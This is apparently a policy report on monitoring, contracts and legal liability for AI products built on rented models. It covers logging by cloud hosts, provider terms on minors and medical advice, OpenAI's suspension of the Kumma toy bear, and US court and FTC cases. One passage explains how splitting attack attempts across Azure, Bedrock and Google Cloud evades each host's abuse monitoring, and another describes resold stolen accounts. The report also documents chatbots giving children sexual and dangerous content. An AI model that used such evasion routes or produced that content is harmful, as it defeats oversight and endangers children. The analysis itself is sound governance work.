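Sending warnings to the customer works well if the customer is the victim. A bank whose credentials have been stolen wants to know and has a security team that can respond. Warnings work less well if the customer is a careless wrapper company with no such team, or is itself the abuser. OpenAI's signal lets the provider act in those cases, but without the text it may have trouble telling a serious threat from a false alarm. When OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models and have people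 review the content that its classifiers flag.

Until its new system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use some of its strongest models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Certain products built on Claude can offer the same option to their business customers. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on this traffic and can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it.

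### When a cloud company runs the model

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models through Amazon Bedrock, and those providers have usually seen none of the customers' content. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* describes the older arrangement, under which AWS did not store customers' prompts or the models' replies, or share them with providers. Providers could not access the accounts in which their models ran. AWS had an automated system for detecting abuse, but no person could read the content.

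This changed when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Customers who wanted the model on Bedrock had to let AWS share their data with Anthropic, and AWS warned them that the data would leave its security boundary. AWS later replaced this requirement. According to its *Data retention*, AWS now keeps prompts and replies for Fable 5 for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review them for abuse because Anthropic requires human review. Anthropic doesn't receive the content. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, has no such requirement, and AWS doesn't retain its traffic.

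Microsoft Azure has a similar split for the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells directly. Microsoft says OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts or replies there. Microsoft's software checks for recurring signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's traffic for closer review, usually by another AI model and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. Some customers can get approval to switch off storage and human review, although automated checks may continue. If those checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on.

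Google Cloud may log prompts to most Google models for up to 90 days if a classifier finds something suspicious, according to its *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Customers with a Google Cloud master agreement are exempt by default. For the strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models, Google Cloud logs all prompts and replies for up to 30 days unless the model's provider has approved an exemption. Both Google and the provider search these logs with automated tools.

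Google Cloud says customers must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, while Anthropic says the stored data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's tools search the data without removing it, but a customer could not confirm this from the two documents. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists several features that customers must turn off or avoid to get zero retention. One of these bases answers on Google Search and stores queries for up to three days, and customers cannot disable the storage.

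Dividing the monitoring among hosts makes it easier to hide a pattern. If an attacker splits 300 attempts equally among Azure, Bedrock and Google Cloud, each host sees only 100. No host sees the whole attack unless the hosts share what they find, and a provider that receives no content from them cannot reconstruct it.

A provider can withdraw a model from a host even if it cannot see how the host's customers use the model. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS announced on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cited a US government export control directive. Products built on Fable 5 lost the model whether or not their developers had done anything wrong. Anthropic has since made Fable 5 generally available on Bedrock again.

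### Downloaded models and resold access

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. A wrapper company that downloads the weights can run the model itself. Its requests then never reach the developer, so the developer can't check or log them. If the wrapper company pays a cloud company to run the downloaded model, the cloud company may be able to monitor it, but the developer still can't.

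This arrangement is becoming more common in the United States. American startups and large companies are adopting Chinese downloadable models because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt, according to a congressional report described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The Republican committee chairs behind the report called the trend a security risk. But an American developer would know just as little as a Chinese one about how people used a model they had downloaded.

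Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine it directly. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* accepts this benefit but points out that the software around an open model can remain hidden. Researchers who have studied the weights still may not know what instructions a company added when building on the model or which documents its product retrieves.

When access is resold, the provider sees the requests but may be wrong about who is sending them. A reseller can open or steal an account and sell the use of it to many people, while the provider's records show one customer. End-user identifiers don't solve this, because a dishonest reseller can omit them or make them up. Logs covering several weeks may help, since a stolen account's traffic is likely to change suddenly. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were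 using illicitly resold model access, as well as cheap open models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

| Arrangement | Who holds the logs | Who can detect abuse | Who can cut off service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | Provider, often for 30 days; wrapper company if it chooses | Provider, across many requests; wrapper company within its own product | Provider |
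| API with no data retention | Wrapper company, if it chooses | Provider's automated checks, generally one request at a time; wrapper company | Provider |
| Model run by a cloud host | Host or nobody, depending on the model and settings; wrapper company if it chooses | Host; provider only if the host gives it access; wrapper company | Host, sometimes at the provider's request |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever controls the computers it runs on; the developer cannot recall it |

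The wrapper company appears in every row as a possible monitor. It is also the company whose ability and willingness to monitor vary most.

### Why a safe model can become an unsafe product

Providers test their models before release, but without the wrapper company's instructions, documents and filters. Each of these can change how the model behaves, so the wrapper company still has reason to test its own product.

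*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies that found such changes. In one, fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) weakened a model's safety behaviour even when the examples were harmless. Another found that adding retrieval could make models less safe. In two more, small changes to the wording or length of a system prompt had a similar effect. A wrapper company could make any of these changes for good commercial reasons without realising that it could affect safety.

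Goh and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's government technology agency, also tested two of the agency's public-facing chatbots before launch. They wrote 1,600 basic prompts asking for things the chatbots should not provide, such as hateful content or unqualified medical advice, then used common attack techniques to turn these into 33,600 harder ones. They sent the prompts to each complete chatbot, as a user would, and measured the share of responses that were safe. An AI model judged whether the chatbots had refused.

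The two chatbots responded in notably different ways, which Goh and colleagues attribute to differences in the chatbots' configuration and context. The tests also revealed risks that the development teams could address before release. This evidence is useful but covers only two chatbots at one agency. The pilot tested finished products without comparing them with the bare models, so it cannot show how much each added part mattered.

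Even a small drop in the rate of safe answers could matter at this scale. If a model answered 99 percent of the 35,200 prompts safely, it would give 352 unsafe answers. If added instructions and documents reduced the rate to 97 percent, it would give 1,056, three times as many, while the provider's own test results stayed the same.

A provider also cannot set the right safety test without knowing what a product is for, because what counts as a safe answer depends on the product. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose user mentions self-harm. A general safety classifier might approve a kind and sensible reply, while the company may want the chatbot not to discuss the subject at all. For a maker of aircraft parts, a wrong technical answer is more dangerous than a rude one, but the reverse may be true for a companion chatbot.

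Some failures come from how a product's components interact. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* describes a hypothetical employee who tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The software retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The language model then writes a reply suited to someone in crisis, and the employer ends up with a formal report about ordinary stress. The example shows how a model could pass every safety test and still be part of a harmful product.

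The provider's tests still matter. Goh and colleagues worry that testing finished products could shift the burden away from the companies that develop the most advanced models, and they intend their tests to supplement those companies' own.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each organisation take on the risk-management tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act usefully, or much more of either than others in the chain. This includes abilities that it has the opportunity to develop. On this view, a provider could not avoid responsibility for spotting repeated attacks just by choosing to keep no logs, and the homework app could not avoid responsibility for its younger users by never asking their age. But the guidance is voluntary, so a wrapper company has to follow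 it only if a contract or a law imposes the same duty.

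## What do the contracts between the layers require, and are they enforced?

Model providers' standard contracts make the wrapper company responsible for most of the work of preventing harm and most of the cost when harm occurs. The providers keep broad rights to monitor their customers and cut them off, but make few binding promises to use those rights. Outsiders can't easily tell how often they do. In the best-documented case, OpenAI suspended the maker of Kumma, a talking teddy bear, one day after a consumer group published what the bear would talk about.

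OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three providers compared here, each divide their terms among several documents. OpenAI's Services Agreement, dated 1 May 2025 in the version discussed below, sets out the commercial terms. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, list what customers may not do. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic commercial terms*, and ConductAtlas dates Anthropic's *Usage Policy* to 12 November 2026. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective from 23 March, add to general API terms that Google (2021) wrote before the boom in language models. Large customers may negotiate different terms.

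### Rules on medicine and children

OpenAI and Anthropic both ban many uses, including weapons development, fraud, hacking and the sexual exploitation of children. Most of these bans concern people who mean to do harm. An honest wrapper company is more likely to be affected by the rules on high-risk fields and products for minors, which differ a good deal among the three providers.

Anthropic's policy allows products such as the clinic's chat assistant to give general information about how a treatment works. But if a product applies that information to one person's circumstances, for example by advising a patient on a medicine's risks, a qualified person must review the advice before the patient receives it. The product must also tell the patient that AI helped produce it. So the assistant could probably explain in general terms why two medicines interact. If a patient writes that she takes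 one of them and asks whether she can add the other, a pharmacist or doctor would have to check the reply first. The two messages may differ by only a few words, and a clinic that bought the assistant to answer patients at night may not have anyone qualified available to check its replies.

OpenAI's rule is looser. Customers may not offer tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and OpenAI leaves "appropriate" undefined. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Google's Gemini API terms forbid medical advice and use in clinical practice altogether. A wrapper company that moved the clinic's assistant from Claude to the Gemini API to save money could therefore break its contract without changing anything else about the product. (Google's cloud platform,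 which also sells Gemini, has separate terms.)

Providers' rules also differ for the homework app with a 13-year-old user. Google bars any app that people under 18 are likely to use, so the app could not lawfully run on the Gemini API. OpenAI's agreement lets a customer serve minors if a parent or guardian consents, and its policies prohibit promoting unhealthy dieting to them. Anthropic allows products for minors but expects extra safeguards, such as age checks, content filters and a way to spot problems. It argues that the organisation running the product is best placed to design these safeguards because it knows how its users behave.

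These rules make the wrapper company or the deployer responsible for nearly all prevention. Some of this makes sense, because the clinic employs the pharmacist and the homework app can ask for a date of birth. But the contracts also make the customer responsible for checking the model's output. OpenAI's customers are "solely responsible" for evaluating whether the replies are accurate and appropriate for their purpose. Anthropic's customers must do the same and must warn their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Google makes its customers responsible for choosing the right safety settings, though it may review apps that use weaker ones.

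### Passing the rules down the chain

A provider has a contract with the wrapper company but usually none with the clinic or the patient. It reaches them through a flow-down clause, which requires a customer to impose the supplier's rules on its own customers. Google has the plainest version, which says developers must require their end users to comply with the law and Google's terms. OpenAI's customers promise not to let end users break its policies, and they accept responsibility for all activity under their account, including what people do through the customer's app.

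If the wrapper company leaves these rules out of its contract with the clinic, the clinic hasn't agreed to follow them. The provider can then act only against the wrapper company, even if the clinic caused the problem. A flow-down clause also depends on the last company's willingness to enforce it.

Anthropic tries to avoid this gap by saying that its policy applies to everyone who sends input to its models, including customers of authorised resellers and end users of products built on Claude. But it requires those products to tell people only that they are using AI, not that the product runs on Claude. A patient may therefore be subject to Anthropic's policy without having seen it or heard of the company. The policy gives Anthropic a reason to block her, but it is unlikely to influence how she behaves.

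Flow-down clauses make even less sense when the end user is a small child, because a toymaker can require its users to follow a usage policy but a four-year-old can't read it. After consumer groups warned parents about AI toys in November 2025, Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told NPR that "it's ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm here", according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

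### Rights to monitor and duties to report

The contracts mostly allow the provider to monitor customers but do not require it to. Google's customers agree that Google may monitor their use of its APIs and may use their apps to look for security problems. Anthropic's customers must answer reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the model. Anthropic also commits to "periodically" auditing organisations that serve minors, without specifying how often.

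By using these rights, a provider could learn some of what it cannot learn from the requests alone. If it had asked the homework app's developer how the app checks ages, or tried the app, it might have found the problem before the girl's father did. But these rights do little if the provider doesn't use them, and the people who would benefit cannot make it do so. Google's API terms expressly give no rights to anyone outside the contract.

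Until late 2022, developers had to submit their applications to OpenAI for review before launch, according to the change log in its usage policies. In October, OpenAI stopped making them wait for approval as long as they followed its rules. In November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it dropped the requirement to register applications and wrote that it would look for violations using automated and manual methods. These changes made it much easier to start a wrapper company, but they also meant that OpenAI would have to find dangerous products after people had begun using them.

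Reporting receives the least attention. OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers must tell the provider promptly if someone gains unauthorised access to their account, but the lists of customer duties in the two commercial agreements don't include telling the provider that a product has hurt someone. Anthropic asks people in its usage policy to report harmful replies but doesn't require it. Both providers commit to reporting child sexual abuse to the authorities or to the American clearing house for such reports. For most other harms, a wrapper company could, under these clauses, receive a hundred complaints about the same fault in a model without passing any on, leaving other companies that use the model to discover the fault themselves.

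### Who pays

Three kinds of clause determine how the companies divide the cost of a lawsuit. A disclaimer limits what the provider promises. All three providers supply their services "as is", although OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation. A liability cap limits what one company can recover from the other. An indemnity commits one company to cover the other's losses when an outsider brings a claim.

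OpenAI and Anthropic cap each side's general liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Google's general API terms cap only Google's liability, at six months' fees. The OpenAI and Anthropic caps do not apply to indemnities, so what each indemnity covers matters more than the cap.

OpenAI and Anthropic indemnify customers against claims that the model's replies infringe copyright or other intellectual property. Customers indemnify the provider against most other claims. OpenAI's customers must cover any claim related to their application, whether or not they did anything wrong. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to what they or their users put into the model, or to breaches of Anthropic's rules, except to the extent that the claims arise from Anthropic's own violations of law. A claim about a bad answer could still count as "related to" the question that prompted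 it, so the two indemnities may differ less than they appear to. Google's general API terms don't indemnify customers, but they require business customers to indemnify Google against claims arising from misuse by them or their end users.

Suppose a wrapper company pays its provider $20,000 a month, and a patient harmed by its product wins $3 million in court.

| The patient wins against | What the contract allows next | Most that could change hands |
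|---|---|---|
| The wrapper company, which uses OpenAI or Anthropic | It can try to recover from the provider, up to 12 months' fees | $240,000, or 8 percent of the award |
| The wrapper company, which uses Google | It can try to recover from Google, up to six months' fees | $120,000, or 4 percent |
| OpenAI | OpenAI can claim the whole award from the wrapper company | $3 million, or whatever the wrapper company has |

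In the first two rows, the wrapper company would probably recover nothing, because it would have to show that the provider had broken a promise, and under the "as is" clauses the provider makes few promises. In the third row, if the wrapper company has only $1 million, OpenAI must bear at least $2 million itself. The contracts therefore shift the loss towards the company in the chain that is most likely to be unable to pay a judgment. They divide the loss only between the companies. Liability law determines whether a court would let such clauses affect the patient's own claim.

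The copyright indemnity shows that providers will accept a risk when customers insist or when the risk clearly comes from training. A wrapper company cannot inspect the training data, so it makes sense for the provider to be liable for it, and Anthropic's indemnity explicitly covers claims about that data. But training also determines how often a model gives a wrong answer about two medicines, and the wrapper company cannot inspect that either. By Calabresi's reasoning, the provider should often bear the cost of those errors too. One practical difference is that large corporate customers worry about copyright claims and have the bargaining power to ask for protection, while harm to their users worries them less directly.

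Even the copyright protection may cover wrapper companies less than it appears to. OpenAI's protection doesn't apply if the customer modified the reply, used it with another company's products, or ignored or switched off OpenAI's safety features. Many wrapper companies routinely edit replies and combine them with their own software.

### The power to cut a customer off

Suspension is the provider's most useful sanction. The provider can impose it without going to court, and the threat works even against a company that can't pay damages, because that company still wants to keep its product running. The threat can therefore restore some of the incentive to comply that liability fails to create.

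OpenAI may suspend a customer that breaks the agreement or its policies, and will try to give notice first. It can also ask the customer to remove an end user, and can remove that user itself if the customer is slow. Anthropic may suspend a customer when it reasonably believes the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules, and its policy also mentions milder steps such as warnings and slower service. Google may suspend access without notice if it reasonably believes the customer has broken its terms, and may end the service for any reason.

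| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for minors | With a parent's or guardian's consent | With extra safeguards | Not if under-18s are likely to use them |
| Tailored medical advice | With "appropriate" involvement of a licensed professional | After review by a qualified person | Not allowed |
| Cap on provider's general liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | Six months' fees |
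| Customer covers claims about | Its app, its content and breaches of the agreement | Inputs and breaches of the rules | Misuse, breaches and content |
| Suspension for breach | With notice where practicable | With notice where practicable | Without notice |

Providers have a commercial reason to suspend customers sparingly, since a suspended customer stops paying and may not come back. OpenAI's agreement commits it to helping a suspended customer return promptly once it has verified that the customer fixed the problem. That is fair to a company that made an honest mistake, but it also means a suspension may be short.

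The agreement also generally bars both companies from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. It makes an exception for sharing information about abusive content when the law requires it or when OpenAI needs to protect its services or other people. Unless a provider uses such an exception or publishes figures, outsiders learn about few suspensions, though they did learn about Kumma's.

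### The Kumma teddy bear

FoloToy, based in Singapore, built the AI toy bear Kumma on OpenAI's GPT-4o and sold it for $99, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. FoloToy was both the wrapper company and the deployer, and the end users were children.

In autumn 2025, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought and tested four AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. Companies market such toys for children aged 3 to 12. Besides Kumma, they tested a robot from Little Learners, a toy from Curio and the Miko 3. The researchers talked to the toys about sex and where to find dangerous objects such as matches and knives. They also told the toys they had to leave, to see whether the toys would discourage them, and two did. They looked at parental controls and what the toys recorded.

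Kumma did worst. Combs (2025) reported that it had very few safeguards, gave detailed instructions for lighting a match, and sometimes discussed sexual topics in conversations lasting more than ten minutes. Futurism's *Model Behavior* adds that it gave advice on where to find pills. Murray and colleagues found that one toy, evidently Kumma, introduced sexual ideas they had not raised. They concluded that toymakers' safeguards varied in effectiveness and could sometimes break down entirely.

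The test was small, and the testers were adults looking for faults, so it doesn't show how often real children had such conversations. That matters less for deciding who was responsible, because a product for small children should be able to handle a few adults raising a list of awkward subjects, and either FoloToy or OpenAI could have run the same test before the bear went on sale.

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy the next day, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics* quotes OpenAI's message to PIRG: "I can confirm we've suspended this developer for violating our policies." FoloToy told PIRG it would withdraw Kumma and conduct a safety audit. The company's website soon listed the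 bear as sold out.

By mid-December Kumma was on sale again. PIRG retested it and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. Combs reports that FoloToy had changed the toy after its internal audit. Neither company published the audit or the terms of the suspension, so parents had to rely on PIRG for evidence that the bear had improved.

It is unclear which model powered the bear after its return. The original ran on GPT-4o, and International Business Times UK reported that the suspension cut off FoloToy's access to that model. OpenAI may have restored access after checking the repairs, as its standard agreement allows, or FoloToy may have moved the bear to another company's model.

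The speed of the repair suggests that FoloToy could have prevented the problem. It may have rewritten the bear's instructions, added a filter or changed the model, and it could have done any of these before selling the first bear. That supports making the wrapper company responsible for prevention, as the contracts do. But FoloToy acted after PIRG's report had led to the loss of its supplier and much of its reputation, not because of the contract.

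### Was OpenAI monitoring?

In its usage policies, which apply to every developer who uses its API, OpenAI states that "we monitor and enforce policies with privacy safeguards in place". The Kumma case is better evidence of enforcement than of monitoring. OpenAI acted within a day of PIRG publishing its evidence, while bank regulators took ten months to turn examiners' findings at Evolve into an order. But nothing public suggests that OpenAI had noticed the bear's conversations earlier, although they passed through its systems.

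Adults also discuss sex with chatbots, so unless FoloToy's instructions mentioned a toy or a child, OpenAI may not have been able to tell from the text alone that the user might be five years old. If the instructions did mention this, a classifier that compared them with the bear's replies could have detected the problem. OpenAI might also have flagged the account and warned FoloToy privately. Without FoloToy's instructions or OpenAI's enforcement records, we cannot tell whether OpenAI could not see the problem, did not look for it or was slow to act.

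PIRG tested the bear by buying one for $99 and talking to it, without needing access to either company's systems. A provider with OpenAI's resources could test a sample of the children's products built on its models in the same way, if it knew which ones they were. OpenAI may not have had a list, because it stopped registering applications in 2022.

Cutting FoloToy off could not by itself keep an unsafe bear off the market, because FoloToy could have switched to another provider or downloaded a model. In early 2026 PIRG tested how hard this would be by signing up for developer accounts at five companies. Futurism reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about the planned product, while Anthropic asked whether it would serve minors. PIRG built a chatbot for an imaginary teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time.

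According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, a developer typically needed only an email address and a credit card. PIRG could presumably have lied to Anthropic, so Anthropic's question does not keep out a determined toymaker. But it does make honest toymakers read the rules for minors, and it gives the provider a clear reason to suspend any that lie.

### Toys since Kumma

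PIRG's March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, identified more than 20 children's toys powered by ChatGPT's technology, four months after OpenAI suspended FoloToy. Da Costa's account also mentions toys that use the Gemini API, which Google's terms forbid outright. If that is right, Google was failing to enforce one of the clearest rules in any of these contracts, even though it could check for violations by searching a toy shop's website.

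It is harder to tell whether the OpenAI toys break their contract. A letter urging the Federal Trade Commission to act on AI toys points out that OpenAI describes ChatGPT as not meant for children under 13 (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). But that advice concerns OpenAI's own app. The clause on minors in its business agreement requires a parent's consent and sets no minimum age, and OpenAI has announced a partnership with the toymaker Mattel. A toy for a six-year-old may therefore comply with the contract even though OpenAI would not recommend ChatGPT to the same child. Finding 20 such toys does not establish 20 violations, but it does show how much OpenAI relies on toymakers to make an adult model suitable for children.

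According to the letter, a search for "AI toys" on Amazon returned more than 2,000 results, priced from under $10 to $999. PIRG tested four toys for its November report. Outside testing can expose a bad product, but a charity with a limited budget cannot check a market of that size.

Senators also questioned FoloToy directly, writing to its chief executive, Larry Wang, in December 2025. A second letter, dated 11 February 2026, asked for clarification and more information (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026). Both letters were addressed to the toymaker, which the contracts also make responsible.

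OpenAI has since given developers more help and somewhat clearer rules. In March 2026 it released ready-made safety instructions for products that teenagers use, covering sexual and violent content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges and other risks. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI described them as a starting point, not a guarantee. They may help a wrapper company that wants to protect its users, but OpenAI wrote them with teenagers in mind, not the small children who play with teddy bears.

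OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes clearer protections for children and teenagers and a new approval requirement for "model-access intermediaries", the businesses that let other companies use OpenAI's models directly. OpenAI must now review and approve these businesses in advance, much as the FDIC expected Lineage to vet a middleware company before working with it. The requirement does not cover a company merely because it builds OpenAI's models into its own product, so a toymaker can still start selling a talking bear that uses them without asking OpenAI first.

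## Whom do American courts and agencies hold liable?

A patient harmed by the clinic's chat assistant has not agreed to the contract between the wrapper company and its model provider, so the contract's liability caps and indemnities generally do not limit what she can claim from either company. Her rights depend on injury law, consumer protection law and, in some fields, discrimination law.

American judges have allowed lawsuits to proceed in two cases, one against a supplier of AI technology and the other against a software vendor. Such companies often argue that they are too far from the harm to be liable. Neither case has produced a finding of liability. The main rulings were on motions to dismiss, where a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would make a valid case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency,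 has acted against companies that sell AI products under their own names, but it withdrew one of the resulting orders in 2025.

### Google and the Character.AI app

Character.AI is an app in which people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024 after months of romantic and sexual conversations with its characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of Garcia's claims go forward.

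In this case, Google had closer ties to Character Technologies than an ordinary model provider has to its customers. According to Garcia's complaint, the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in November 2021 to start Character Technologies. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in 2023, and in August 2024 the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal that licensed the startup's model to Google and brought both founders back.

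Character Technologies was not a wrapper company when Sewell used the app. In an August 2024 statement that Willison quotes, it said it had needed to "pre-train" its own models when it started. The best-known American ruling on a supplier's liability therefore concerns a company accused of helping another build a model, not one that rented out a finished model.

Garcia's first theory treated Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable for harm done by the finished product if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker "substantially" participated in building it into the product in a way that made the product defective.

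Conway wrote that Google would not be a component maker if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the app's model "was invented and initially built at Google", that Google had contributed intellectual property to it, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. Conway thought these allegations were enough to suggest substantial participation. She contrasted them with an earlier case in which a company's work designing car seats with the carmaker Saturn did not count as substantial participation. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which Garcia said had led her son to read too much into its words.

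Part of this theory would fit an ordinary API sale better than it fit Google's role, because nobody would dispute that the provider had supplied the model. The patient would still have to show that the model was defective or that the provider had helped design the assistant. If the model regularly gave dangerous answers about common medicines, she could argue that it was defective. If the wrapper company had deleted the warnings, she would have a much weaker case against a provider that had never heard of the clinic.

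Garcia's second theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. This requires that the main company committed a wrong and that the helper actually knew of it and substantially assisted. Conway took much of the test from cases about banks whose customers had committed fraud. In one, a Wells Fargo investigator had allegedly looked into a customer's accounts and quickly found unusual activity, which was enough to suggest that the bank knew about a Ponzi scheme. In another, ignoring "red flags" was not enough to show knowledge.

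Google's employees had studied the dangers of its chatbot models before the founders left. Conway reasoned that if Garcia's allegations were true, Google could have known that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Routine services open to everyone do not count as assistance. The Supreme Court ruled for Twitter on this ground when victims of terrorism sued it over the Islamic State's use of the platform. Google's services, by contrast, were allegedly available only to sophisticated customers and tailored to Character Technologies. Ordinary API access, which almost anyone can buy, looks more like Twitter's service.

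The knowledge requirement gives providers an incentive to learn less about their models. Careful research into a model's dangers can later help to prove that the provider knew about them, and a provider that keeps no logs knows less. The component theory partly offsets this incentive, because strict product liability does not depend on what the maker knew.

Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not yet consider evidence of what Google or Character Technologies had done to fix the early problems. Such evidence might have defeated the claim that Google had actual knowledge. Google denied the factual basis of both theories. A spokesperson said Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

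In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October, after the settlement. No court resolved the dispute, and the settlement does not show that Google was liable. The May 2025 ruling does not bind other courts, although other plaintiffs can use its reasoning.

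### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

Conway also had to decide whether an app can be a "product", since strict product liability does not apply to services. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and information as products. Conway therefore let Garcia bring product liability claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The design claims included the app's failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems and the characters' human mannerisms.

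This distinction may hurt the patient's case, because she is complaining about a false statement, which a company could call information rather than design. Her lawyer would probably argue instead that the product lacked a filter or a pharmacist's review, or that the model was trained to answer when it should decline. She could also sue for negligence, which does not require a product. Under the Florida rule that Conway applied, a company owes a duty of care if it creates a foreseeable risk and is in a position to control it. Each company in a chain would probably argue that another one controlled the risk.

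The defendants also argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all the claims. Conway allowed them to rely on their users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech. If a higher court decides that the output is speech, all companies in the chain will gain a defence, and claims about what a chatbot said will be the hardest to win.

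### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023, he sued Workday, not the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

American employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday wasn't Mobley's employer. He argued that it could still be liable, either as an "employment agency" or as the employers' agent. The judge rejected the first argument because nothing suggested that Workday recruited candidates. But she accepted the second in July 2024, because the employers had plausibly handed over to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*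 (2026). Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that this allowed claims under the federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination. The agency that enforces those laws had filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable.

Under the agent theory, whether a vendor counts as an employer's agent depends on what work the employer delegated to it. A vendor can be an agent if its software rejects applicants, because that is part of a recruiter's work, but a spreadsheet maker does not become one just because a recruiter sorts applicants in a spreadsheet. Hiring an agent does not free an employer from its own duties, so a rejected applicant may be able to sue both companies.

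The theory would be harder to extend to the model provider. Suppose a wrapper company sells an employer a screening tool that runs on a rented model. The employer has delegated its screening to the wrapper company, but it may have no dealings with the model provider, which performs the same service for a poetry app. To hold the provider liable, an applicant would probably have to argue that the wrapper company had in turn delegated the decision to the model, or rely on another theory, such as that the model was a defective component.

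Mobley's case does not test that situation, because he sued three months after ChatGPT's release and the rejections he first complained about almost certainly came from older screening software, not from a rented language model. According to FMG Law, in June 2026 the court also let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software might penalise signs correlated with disability or illness, such as employment gaps. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone or whether Workday was in fact an agent.

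### The FTC's orders against DoNotPay and Rytr

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices without waiting for an injured person to sue. In September 2024 it announced cases against several companies that sold or promoted AI products. The cases against DoNotPay and Rytr show that the agency can treat a company's claims about its product differently from what customers do with it.

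DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and employed no lawyers to check it. Under an order finalized in early 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming without evidence that its service performed as well as a professional. A company in this position cannot blame its model supplier, because it wrote the advertisements itself.

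Rytr sold an AI writing tool with a feature for generating reviews and testimonials, which could produce a convincing product review from a few words. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews, and the FTC alleged that the feature's "likely only use" was to create fake ones, according to Hogan Lovells. Rytr had not posted any reviews itself, but JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* explains that the FTC relied partly on the theory that a company can break the law by giving others the means to deceive. In December 2024 Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering any such feature, without admitting liability.

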